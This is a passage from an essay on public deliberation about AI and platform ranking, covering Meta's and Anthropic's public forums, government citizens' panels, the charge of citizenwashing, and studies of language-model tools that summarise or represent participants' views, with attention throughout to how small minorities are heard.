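The 2024 forum put similar questions to participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta reports 887 participants, while Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports roughly 1,000. Participants supported agents that remember past conversations, respond to emotional cues and adapt to local culture, particularly if users are informed and have some control. The lab's summary gives these final preferences without before-and-after figures. The lab also announced that Meta would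 disclose more about how it used the results, and that the lab would call participants from every forum since 2022 to explain Meta's response. This was a sensible reform, but Meta's 2026 page on the climate forum does not reflect it.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the aim was to gather feedback on questions the industry was already considering. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. During the discussions they became more open to risky uses if there were safeguards, such as asking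 the user's permission before completing an action.

*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, quotes a Cohere executive saying that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". A company can easily welcome advice that supports what it is already doing. In its own account, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Meta lists the findings and says it hopes to consult further, but reports no product change.

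Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab promised another industry-wide forum in 2026 with more companies. Meta's list in June did not include one, and the lab's page for a July symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, listed only the 2025 event.

Meta also held a forum on smart glasses and other wearable devices in November 2025, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that Americans consistently wanted individuals to decide how people use the devices in public, while Indians slightly preferred to leave this to governments. If Meta had pooled the answers and applied one rule everywhere, the Americans could have outvoted the Indians because there were 50 more of them. Meta reported each country's results separately, and its product teams "receive briefings" on them.

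### Anthropic's public constitution

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*). The best known is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, called a constitution, and it wanted to see what would happen if members of the public wrote one.

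About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's through Polis. Anthropic kept those that scored well on group-informed consensus, which multiplies together the support within each group. This excluded principles that divided the groups, even if most people liked them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic then removed duplicates, slightly changed the wording and trained a research model on the result. Anthropic later used one of the principles to train a model that it released.

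A large group could not impose a principle that a smaller one rejected, so this was not quite majority rule. For very small minorities, though, that description is largely right. Suppose someone had proposed that the model should not treat a minority dialect as rude, and 30% of each of two groups had agreed. The others did not oppose the dialect's speakers but saw no need for the principle. The score would have been about 0.09, and the principle would have been dropped.

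The scoring rule also mattered less than Anthropic's later decisions about how to merge and reword the principles and which of them to use in a product. Even if every group had supported all of the principles, the company could have chosen just one.

### How much power moved

Ovadya and his co-authors, two of whom worked at Meta, propose a scale for comparing such exercises by how much of a decision has passed from a company or government to a democratic process. The scale was inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table's examples apply it to the reliability weight on the hospital posts.

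| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company sets the weight at 0.2 |
| 1 | Informs the company, which interprets the result as it likes | A panel asks for "more reliability" and the company chooses 0.3 |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a method fixed in advance | A panel sets 0.6, which the company may reject only if a trial shows a harm named beforehand |
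| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | A panel sets 0.6 and the company adopts it |
| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions, and binds | The company must call a panel before any large change to the weight |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Public bodies choose which settings go to panels, and by what rules |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Meta's AI forums as level 1 and Collective Constitutional AI as arguably level 1. Meta's climate and metaverse forums also fit level 1, since Meta chose when to hold them, what to ask and what to do with the answers. Anthropic could have kept its veto and still reached level 2 by setting in advance how it would merge the principles and on what grounds it could reject one.

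A higher level is not necessarily safer for a minority. Suppose the panel on hostile posts votes to raise the penalty to 8 despite the objections of its eight dialect speakers. At level 1 the company can decline, perhaps because its staff have noticed the classifier's error rates, but at level 3 it must obey. Ovadya and colleagues warn that it can be risky to bind an organisation to a process that leaves people uninformed or represents them badly, and they propose a separate checklist for judging the quality of the process. The checklist includes whether the most affected people contributed information and how easily someone could manipulate the process. By that standard the climate forum was not ready for level 3, because its members did not know how well the options worked.

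### Advice as a first step or a substitute

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping forums advisory. Brent Harris, then a Meta vice president, told Platformer that the company should not make so many of these decisions alone. In *Governing social media*, an opinion article in The Hill, Meta said it had asked lawmakers to write rules for the internet, and that without them too many decisions fall to private companies. A forum adds informed public opinion to the advice companies already get from experts. Broxmeyer argues that forums should address principles because the technology changes quickly, and a binding decision on a specific feature could soon be out of date.

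Advisory forums also give companies practice. Ovadya and colleagues think an organisation that hands over too much power at once may discredit the idea. They also think it is fairer to compare a forum with what the company did before than with an ideal democracy. Forums may also become cheaper, since Stanford's software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members and intervenes when people are rude. Democracy Technologies, reporting on the 2023 forum, saw room for improvement but expected that a small team could eventually run such events at very low cost.

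The main objection is that a company can ask the public for advice instead of giving it power over decisions. The company can then cite the results it likes, ignore the others and still say it consulted the public, which critics call "citizenwashing". Members of the climate forum seem to have seen this risk. A clear majority wanted Meta to use similar processes for other decisions, but BIT noted that their support depended on Meta acting on what they said.

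The record so far favors the critics. Between 2022 and 2025 Meta held six forums, counting the industry-wide one, and none moved above level 1. If advisory forums were a step towards shared control, we would expect Meta to have promised to adopt some kinds of result from at least one of them. However, four years is a short time for a company to change how it governs itself, and outsiders may not see some of the forums' effects, such as a product team dropping a proposal after reading the results.

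Meta already binds itself to the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, so it cannot easily argue that it is unable to bind itself. But the board was not designed to represent the public, and its broader policy advice is only level 1, so Meta is free to ignore its objection to replacing fact-checkers. The company's representative forums have had only advisory power. Meta could take a modest step toward combining representation with binding power by holding its next forum on a single feed setting at level 2 and publishing the grounds for a veto before the members meet.

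## Panels run by governments, and capture by organisers

A government, unlike Meta, can turn a panel's advice into law for every platform in the country. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and an American county have put questions about AI or online platforms to panels chosen by lot. But governments have policies to defend, and the department that commissions a panel usually chooses the question, the experts and the firm that runs the meetings. Capture by organisers is harder to spot in these panels than an outvoted minority, because much of it happens before the members arrive.

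### Taiwan's poll and the laws that followed

In March 2024 Taiwan held an online Deliberative Poll on how large platforms should use AI to promote "information integrity", a subject that included misinformation and deepfakes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* that it sent 200,000 random text messages, received 1,760 valid replies and brought 447 people together for an afternoon in 44 groups. People who worked in digital industries filled 12 of the groups. About 88% of participants had a college degree. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part, and the ministry's weighting plan gave the islands' share to the other regions.

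None of the proposals in the ministry's results was about ranking. The closest would have required platforms to disclose the AI algorithms they use to analyse content and data. Support for it fell by 27.5 percentage points during the event, to 55.6%, by far the largest change on any proposal. The ministry gives no reason for the fall, though members may have learned that disclosure could help scammers. Only two proposals clearly gained support, both slightly. One would add information integrity to the tests at the ministry's own AI evaluation centre.

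*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the four questions that members discussed. One was whether stronger self-regulation or stronger government supervision was better. Afterwards 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both. The poll therefore did not show which members would choose if they could have only one. The other three questions all began "How should large platforms use AI", which left little room to answer that they shouldn't.

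Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, described a more decisive result in an interview on archive.tw (2025). Tang recalled telling participants that most of them wanted political advertisements to carry digital signatures and platforms to pay for the damage caused by unsigned ones. They wanted the government to slow the connections of any company that refused liability. The legislature passed a Digital Signature Act in May and an Anti-Fraud Act in July, and Tang said that deepfake advertising had essentially stopped by the following year.

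The ministry's published results contain no question about signatures, liability for damage or slower connections. Members may have raised these ideas in discussion, which a questionnaire would not have counted. But, as with the two accounts of Meta's climate forum, an outsider cannot tell how many people supported each one. The ministry also wrote that the opinions it collected would "correspond to" an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed, so it is unclear whether the panel changed the bill or merely agreed with it. The new rules in both accounts concern advertising, not the order of posts. Still, Taiwan had laws on a closely related subject within four months, a far more concrete result than any of Meta's forums produced.

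### What three Canadian assemblies wanted from ranking

The Canadian Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with ranking more directly. The Public Policy Forum, a non-partisan think tank, led the project with money from the federal government and a private foundation.

The Public Policy Forum's *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2021) sets out the values of the first assembly's 39 members. They wanted platforms to ensure that "accurate, quality content is privileged over sensationalized content" and technology to "amplify rather than suppress diverse voices". These values can conflict, since a feed that uses a publisher's reputation to measure accuracy may rank a small community's newspaper low.

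The second assembly, of 42 people, considered penalties for spreading disinformation. According to the Public Policy Forum's *Canadian Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022), members wanted platforms to work with a new regulator on "algorithmic changes that reduce the prevalence of disinformation". They also wanted platforms to show the regulator and accredited researchers how their algorithms amplify information, and to get users' informed consent before displaying "algorithmically derived content".

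Canada's heritage minister requested the third assembly. The Public Policy Forum's *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022) reports that its 45 members wanted users to have "full control over the content they see". They also wanted each platform to set up a committee to ensure that under-represented groups' perspectives were "integrated and promoted". A user with full control could filter those perspectives out, and the recommendations do not specify which should take priority. They are a reasonable list of demands for a regulator, but would be little help to an engineer deciding whether to weight reliability at 0.2 or 0.6.

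Peter MacLeod, who chaired all three assemblies, assessed their influence in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. He wrote that the government's online harms bill drew heavily on the first assembly. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. MacLeod concluded that even good recommendations risk being sidelined without a formal link to lawmaking.

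### Two panels in 2026

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience finished on 22 November 2026. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries made 23 recommendations and handed them to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists safe social media, AI and information integrity among the main topics, but does not mention ranking.

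In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, including questions of bias, accuracy and the environmental impact of data centres. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. The assembly was about the county's own services, and New America's account does not mention ranking.

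### What counted as agreement

| Panel | How members approved a proposal | What happened to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | No collective vote; a score of 6 or more out of 10 counted as support | The ministry published the percentage in support |
| Canada, 2020 | Consensus | Facilitators telephoned every member to ask what they disagreed with |
| Canada, 2021 and 2022 | Every member endorsed the final recommendations | Members could add signed minority reports |
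| EU, 2026 | The Commission's announcement gives no threshold | The announcement mentions none |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | "Strong consensus", without a figure | New America does not describe the objections |

"Consensus" can mean different things. In Barry and colleagues' collection, MacLeod defines it as most members accepting a decision as fair, and warns that insisting on unanimity can produce superficial compromises. Yet the second and third Canadian assemblies reported that their members unanimously endorsed every recommendation. Unanimity is less surprising in the third assembly, because 39 of its 45 members had served on an earlier one and volunteered to return.

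Tang has described a stricter rule in Taiwan, under which people had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go forward. The ministry's account of its methods does not include this rule. If organisers applied it, and each of the nine had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, an idea would have only a 39% chance of going forward. An unfamiliar complaint from a dialect speaker would probably have a lower chance.

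### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, make the most detailed case that organisers have captured public panels on technology. They attended every session of the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, which had 150 members from across the EU, and Belgium's 2024 panel on AI, which had 60 Belgian members. They took notes, spoke to organisers, facilitators and members, and catalogued the experts. They argue that organisers steered the framing, process and outcome of both panels, so that members endorsed policies that technology companies had already shaped by lobbying.

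The way organisers frame a question limits what a panel discusses. The Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which assumed that someone ought to develop them. Experts said little about who owned the technology or how it made money. The briefing document's first example of a benefit was trying on clothes while shopping online. The Belgian organisers likewise treated the growth of AI as inevitable and stressed that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China.

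Process covers how members learned and talked. On the first weekend of the virtual worlds panel, members waited until the end of the last day for answers to their questions, and an improv troupe answered the same questions alongside the experts. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke at the second session, where organisers showed the company's promotional video without any critical response. At the third session, a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. In Belgium, a moderator cut off a member who was asking why a discussion of AI in warfare had left out Israel.

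The outcome is what the members produce and how it is used. More than a quarter of the virtual worlds panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and jobs. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. When the Commission published its strategy that July, it cited the panel mainly where the recommendations supported its own arguments. The Belgian panel met after EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, and its members wrote broad, non-binding "visions".

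### Whether agreement is evidence of capture

Petit and Oleart accept that some narrowing of a topic is inevitable and that a panel may agree with existing policy for good reasons. Many Europeans might want investment in new technology however the question was worded. The study had no comparison group with a different question or different experts, so it cannot show how much the framing changed the recommendations. Its findings also depend on the observers' judgement. They call the virtual worlds panel's perspective "neoliberal", but someone with other politics might have called it practical. In Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups and the plenary sessions, which had interpreters.

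The Canadian assemblies show why a panel's agreement with its sponsor's plans is a poor test of capture. The ministry that requested the third assembly wanted to regulate platforms, and the members recommended a regulator. If agreement proved capture, Canada's government would have captured its panel to restrain technology companies, while the Commission captured its own to support them. Both are possible, but members in both places may also have been giving their own views.

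The organisers' actions are better evidence of capture than the members' conclusions. The Belgian organisers changed the experts for the final session because they thought members had been too critical of AI, and described this as restoring balance. But according to Petit and Oleart, none of the earlier experts had attacked AI outright, and most had presented it positively, so the organisers seem to have been correcting the members' opinions rather than an imbalance among the experts.

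The organisers had a better argument for giving no briefing at the start. They wanted to hear "what citizens thought or felt" about AI before experts told them what it was. This might reduce the organisers' influence, but the opening session also included a demonstration of 15 uses of AI, and the suggested reading included a book by Microsoft's president.

Petit and Oleart also object that panels of individuals push aside trade unions, campaign groups and parties, and they share Lafont's worry that panels bypass the wider public. MacLeod sees an advantage in choosing people by lot, because they have no stake in the industry, whereas ordinary consultations favour lobbyists and well-organised interests. He is right that a seat for every organised group would bring the lobbyists back. But unions and rights groups could give evidence without having a vote. The Belgian panel heard from more than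 40 experts, but they included no critical voices from unions or rights groups.

Organisers of a future panel could test the effect of framing by asking a random half of the tables how virtual worlds should develop, and the other half whether public money should support them at all. If both halves recommended similar investment, the charge of citizenwashing would look much weaker.

### How the two kinds of capture help each other

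An organiser can create a majority by leaving out the option that most members prefer. Suppose a ministry asks the panel of 100 to set the penalty for hostile posts. The eight dialect speakers want 2. Of the other 92, half want 4 and half want 9, so their average is 6.5, as in the earlier example. In a vote between 4 and the current penalty of 6, the panel would choose 4 by 54 to 46.

If the ministry offers only a penalty of 6 or 8, the same 54 people vote for 6. The ministry can then truthfully announce that a majority supports the current penalty, although it was nobody's first choice. The dialect speakers are in that majority, so a researcher counting how often they lose would record this vote as a win for them.

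Requiring consensus can also hide the objections of the eight dialect speakers. Suppose the ministry wants a recommendation that everyone can sign. The members can't all agree on a number, so they agree that penalties should be "firm but fair". All 100 sign, and the ministry decides that 6 is firm but fair. The dialect speakers could in theory have vetoed the recommendation, but they would have had to hold up 92 people at the end of a long weekend over a sentence that sounded reasonable.

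Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, note that group discussion often produces compromises that miss the needs of small communities, and cite an argument that voting preserves dissent. They helped a panel in the Swiss city of Winterthur combine the two. The panel had 381,500 francs to give to cultural projects, and its members chose to allocate half by discussion and half by the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each member control of an equal part of the money. Each part can go only to projects that member voted for.

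With 35 members present, each member's equal share of that half would be about 5,450 francs. Six members who agreed could therefore fund a project costing 30,000 francs, the largest grant the panel made, even if the other 29 disliked it. The panel chose 18 projects this way and 17 by discussion. The method suits a budget or a long list of signals, but not a single setting such as the penalty.

### Independent stewardship

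One safeguard is to have someone other than the sponsor run the panel, but a hired contractor may not be independent of the sponsor. Missions Publiques, a French consultancy, helped run the virtual worlds panel and organised the Belgian one. Petit and Oleart report that the firm had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic. A firm that hopes for the next contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, even if nobody asks it to.

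In Canada a think tank acted as an intermediary between the government and the assemblies. This was an improvement, but the government still provided part of the money and requested the third assembly. An independent steward would be more secure if it had several years' funding agreed in advance and a board that included the policy's critics. The steward would still have its own opinions, so it should publish the question, the briefing and the list of experts early enough for outsiders to object.

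### Control of the agenda and the witnesses

Members can resist a narrow menu of options if they can add to it. In the last weekend of drafting, the first Canadian assembly formed six groups to work on issues that members had proposed. The third assembly went beyond its mandate to call for affordable internet access in remote areas. One of its members, Melanie Watson, still complained in a minority report that the assembly had hardly discussed Canadian content or the waste from discarded devices.

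If adding an option takes a majority vote, the members who most need that option may not get it. Letting any four members add an option or call a witness would help both the dialect speakers and the religious minority. On the hostile posts, one of the eight could propose a penalty of 4 and ask a linguist to explain the classifier's mistakes. This would take more time, and some additions would be eccentric. It would not help a group with no seat, so outside groups should also be able to nominate some witnesses.

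### Minority reports

The Canadian assemblies invited members to publish their own comments beside the recommendations. In 2021 five did so, but only one, James Davies, disagreed with a recommendation. He pointed out that a proposed offence of "conspiring with others" to spread disinformation would let off anyone who acted alone. All the members, including Davies, had endorsed the text. Of the four comments in 2022, one was a song about turning off the computer and another praised the assembly. In a third, Fauzia Bajwa supported the proposed regulator but warned that large technology companies might come to control it.

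There may have been so few objections because members largely agreed, or because those with serious complaints were discouraged by having to write under their own names after everyone else had endorsed the report. The first assembly's private telephone calls were probably a better way to find dissent, though they took place before the final text and the answers were not published separately. Organisers could combine the two methods by holding a secret vote on each recommendation, publishing the count and letting objectors add unsigned reasons.

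A count for the whole panel might still conceal a small group, since eight objections out of 100 look like ordinary disagreement. Organisers would also need to report whether the objections came from the same people or from people with a trait in common, which requires knowing members' backgrounds. The Public Policy Forum states that its lottery did not select members by ethnicity, income or education, although MacLeod later wrote that quotas covered ethnicity and socioeconomic background. Very small groups would also need some protection, because a published breakdown could reveal how each of their members voted.

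### A duty to respond

A government could promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and explain any refusal. Paris has gone further with its permanent citizens' assembly, whose role has been part of the city council's rules since 2021. Claudia Chwalisz, whose organisation DemocracyNext promotes such assemblies, describes in Barry and colleagues' collection how members, politicians and officials met three times to turn 43 ideas about homelessness into a bill with 20 measures. The assembly approved the bill unanimously, the council passed it in July 2024, and the city promised to review progress after a year.

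When members and officials write the bill together, officials can't quietly reinterpret a vague recommendation later. But joint drafting also gives officials another chance to steer the result, since they know what the law and the budget allow and can declare an idea impractical. The assembly's final vote offers some protection, provided that members can still see which of the 43 ideas were dropped and why.

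A duty to respond protects much less against biased framing. If organisers have already excluded the options a ministry dislikes, the ministry can readily accept every recommendation. The duty should therefore extend to minority reports and to any option that members requested but could not vote on. In the example of the hostile posts, the ministry would have to explain in public why the panel could choose 6 or 8 but not 4.

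## Tests of software that summarises a group's views

A panel's reported answer also depends on who summarises its members' views. When hundreds or thousands of people take part, nobody can read everything they write, so organisers have begun to use language models to draft statements and sort opinions. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that this could make very large deliberations affordable, because a model can do the reading that would otherwise need teams of trained facilitators. They also warn that minority viewpoints are often scarce in the text models learn from and in the summaries they produce.

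Suppose the 100 members discussing hostile posts each write a paragraph, and a model summarises the paragraphs as "members want firm penalties for abuse, applied accurately". The eight dialect speakers had explained how often the classifier misreads their harmless posts, but the summary omits this, so the operator's engineers never learn it. Nobody outvoted the eight or told them to be quiet, and they would find nothing false in the summary.

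### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system for drafting group statements is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five. Each group took a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and went through these steps:

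1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging from what that person wrote.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the process until it has four finalists.
5. The group's members rank the finalists themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
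6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
7. The software drafts revised statements using the critiques, the members rank them, and each member says whether the new winner is better than the old one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to one another, so they can't interrupt or dominate, but they also can't ask follow-up questions.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins, however much the minority dislikes it.

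### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as a mediator, trained these mediators, and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, though the machine produced a statement in seconds rather than several minutes.

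Groups also agreed more afterwards. In one set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. Groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement converged similarly, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

High rankings are weak evidence of good deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the software found wording that everyone could tolerate. The 100 members who signed "firm but fair" in the earlier example would have ranked that phrase highly too. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection,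 writing that a group statement can describe several views and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement.

### Whether minority critiques counted

To test how the machine treated minorities, the researchers placed each opinion and group statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight of the minority's opinions in the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques moved the statements towards the minority's views.

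Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the minority's average 0.2. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at about 0.58. The shift is real but small, and it reflects only which side the statement takes. A statement can move towards the middle by becoming vaguer, without including any of the minority's reasons. Outside raters who compared the machine's statements with those of the human mediators thought the machine captured the majority's perspective better, and saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

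People's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26% of the time. The researchers found no sign that groups shown more majority-leaning statements shifted further towards the majority. Members may still have worked out from the statements that most others disagreed with them, the kind of social comparison Sunstein described.

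A minority in these experiments was usually one or two people out of five who happened to disagree about one question. A smaller minority would often have no member in a group of five to write a critique. If organisers split a panel of 100 at random into 20 such groups, about 13 would have no dialect speaker.

### A guarantee for every group

The minority weight of 0.36 is also an average, whereas Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, want a guarantee that holds every time. To illustrate the danger, they describe a model that drafts 100 statements, 99 of them neutral and one insulting to a minority. If voters see no difference among the neutral drafts, and slightly more than half prefer the insulting one, the Schulze method chooses the insulting draft.

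They propose the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin's work on voting. A group *T* among *n* voters can block a statement *a* if

$$\text{share of all statements that everyone in } T \text{ prefers to } a \; > \; 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

A group of 30% can therefore block a statement if its members all prefer the same 70% or so of the alternatives. With 16 drafts, the eight dialect speakers could block one that they all ranked last, because they need to prefer more than 92% of the drafts to it, and the other 15 make up 94%. They could not block their second-worst draft. The four members of the religious minority would need more than 96%, so they could not block any draft unless there were at least 26.

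This protects a group this small better than a supermajority rule does, but a veto can only remove statements. If none of the 16 drafts mentions the dialect, blocking the worst one leaves 15 that also omit it. The veto's strength also depends on what the model tends to write. An operator that controlled the prompt could fill the list with drafts it liked, and Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the statements. They tested their method on simulated people, using ChatGPT to generate both the statements and the preferences.

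In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who designed the machine, describe the voting rule as a visible control that designers could adjust, for instance to amplify minority voices. For an earlier version, researchers tried a rule based only on the most dissatisfied participant. That rule relied on comparing how strongly people felt, which may reward exaggeration. Rankings reduce the incentive to exaggerate but, like the median in the earlier example, don't show how much the minority has at stake.

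### Minority views in long summaries

A model that summarises a thousand comments has to leave most of them out. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised the opinions of 3,000 Americans on ten questions, including whether social media should require real names. They used ratings from 4,500 more people to train a model that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary captures a particular person's opinion.

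The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries captured these self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on a question about how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than other opinions, while the difference for opinions picked at random was about 0.001.

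The gaps are small but not trivial, since the best and worst models differed by only 0.05 to 0.1 on this kind of score. Some gap is probably unavoidable, because even a careful human summary of 1,000 comments would give less room to a point that three people made. The scores are also imprecise, because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's own (about 0.48), though much better than those of general-purpose models. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

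Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that summaries depend on the order of the comments, though their abstract also mentions this as a risk. When two models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's place in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary captured it.

### Choosing which opinions go forward

Software can select a few of people's actual comments instead of rewriting their views. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several methods of choosing the comments. They used data from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on some of one another's. The data came from samples of roughly 100 to 300 Americans discussing the right to protest. Remesh's software had predicted the votes that participants did not cast.

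The researchers measured representation by the share of people who approved of none of the chosen opinions. For coverage, they found the unchosen opinion that was least like anything on the list. Redundancy was the share of the list that repeated other items. These are the main results for the two most divisive questions:

| Method | What it selects | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The opinions with the most approvals | Simple to run | No better than random choice at representing people, and usually the worst coverage |
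| Bridging | Opinions with the highest minimum approval across political groups | Most agreement between groups | Represents fewer people than proportional methods, and needs to know people's politics |
| Diversity | Opinions as unlike one another as possible | Best coverage and least redundancy | No guarantee for any group, however large |
| Proportional methods | Opinions that satisfy versions of justified representation | Represent the most people when the list is very short | Less agreement between groups than bridging |

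The researchers' own method performed best for lists of two or three opinions. It starts from justified representation, the minimum guarantee for large groups that agree on something. It is also designed to choose opinions that each represent about the same number of people and are not too similar. The similarity setting is surprisingly loose, because two opinions can count as similar even when 80% of participants voted differently on them.

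Proportional selection therefore seems clearly better than picking the most popular comments. But the researchers' method did best on short lists, and the eight dialect speakers are guaranteed representation only on lists of at least 13 comments.

One of the measures could also hide the absence of a group's views. The researchers divided participants into five political groups, found the share of each group that the list left unrepresented, and reported the median. If four groups had 5% unrepresented and the fifth had 100%, the median would still be 5%. The researchers chose the median so that one badly served group would not dominate the result, but an auditor looking for majority capture would want to see that group's result first.

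### Agents that deliberate for people

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents take users' place in most of the discussion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. The agent joins deliberations at regular intervals, writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the available statements and sometimes drafts a new one. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from the agents' rankings. Users can correct anything their agent wrote, but they may not know which deliberations it has joined. By late May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

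Low and colleagues tested indirectly how faithfully agents represented their users, by measuring how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. They reasoned that agents should differ if their users do. The more obvious test would be to ask users for their own opinions and compare them with the agents'. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 for those written after an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

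This suggests that the agents were partly giving the underlying model's view. The comparison is far from conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the users who did those interviews may have differed from the rest. If the agents were giving the model's view, delegation is especially risky for people with unusual views. For example, if a dialect speaker's notes never mention the classifier, her agent could argue for firm penalties in her name.

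Low and colleagues also had two language models judge whether the site's winning statements represented the agents better than a summary from a single model. One judge chose the site's statement in 62% of the clear cases and the other in 93%. But the judges had only the agents' notes and opinions, so a statement could match the notes even if the notes were wrong about the user.

Agents may also agree more readily than people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the initial answers of people in 100 real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairest comparisons. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. The gap may not be the same size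 for ranking weights, which have no right answer as a logic puzzle does, but the finding is still a reason to distrust a near-unanimous result from agents alone.

### Letting members correct the text

A right to amend the summary would help only if members used it. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably not looked. In the Habermas Machine experiments, commenting on the draft was part of every full round, and participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In another experiment, groups saw some revisions that used their critiques and some that ignored them. They ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher, so people were not just favouring the version they had worked on. A panel should therefore set aside time for everyone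 to read and correct the draft.

Even then, the software determines how each correction is used. A stronger right would let any four members attach a paragraph in their own words that no model could shorten or merge. If each member could sign only one, a panel of 100 would produce at most 25 paragraphs, few enough for an operator to read. The eight dialect speakers could use this right to report the error rates. Anthropic gave participants no similar right when it merged and reworded their principles for its public constitution.

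### Checking the summary group by group

Auditors could score a summary separately for each group, but they would have to choose the groups beforehand. Zhu and colleagues counted an opinion as a minority one if the person holding it described it that way or if its content was unusual. Fewer than 10% of the minority opinions in their study met both definitions. Neither definition would reliably find the dialect speakers, who might think most people agree with them and make their point in ordinary words.

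Very small groups are also hard to audit with scores. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 0.15, the average for eight people has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the typical gap that Zhu and colleagues found. A single summary could represent the eight quite badly without the audit detecting it. It would be simpler to show them the draft and ask whether it includes their main point.

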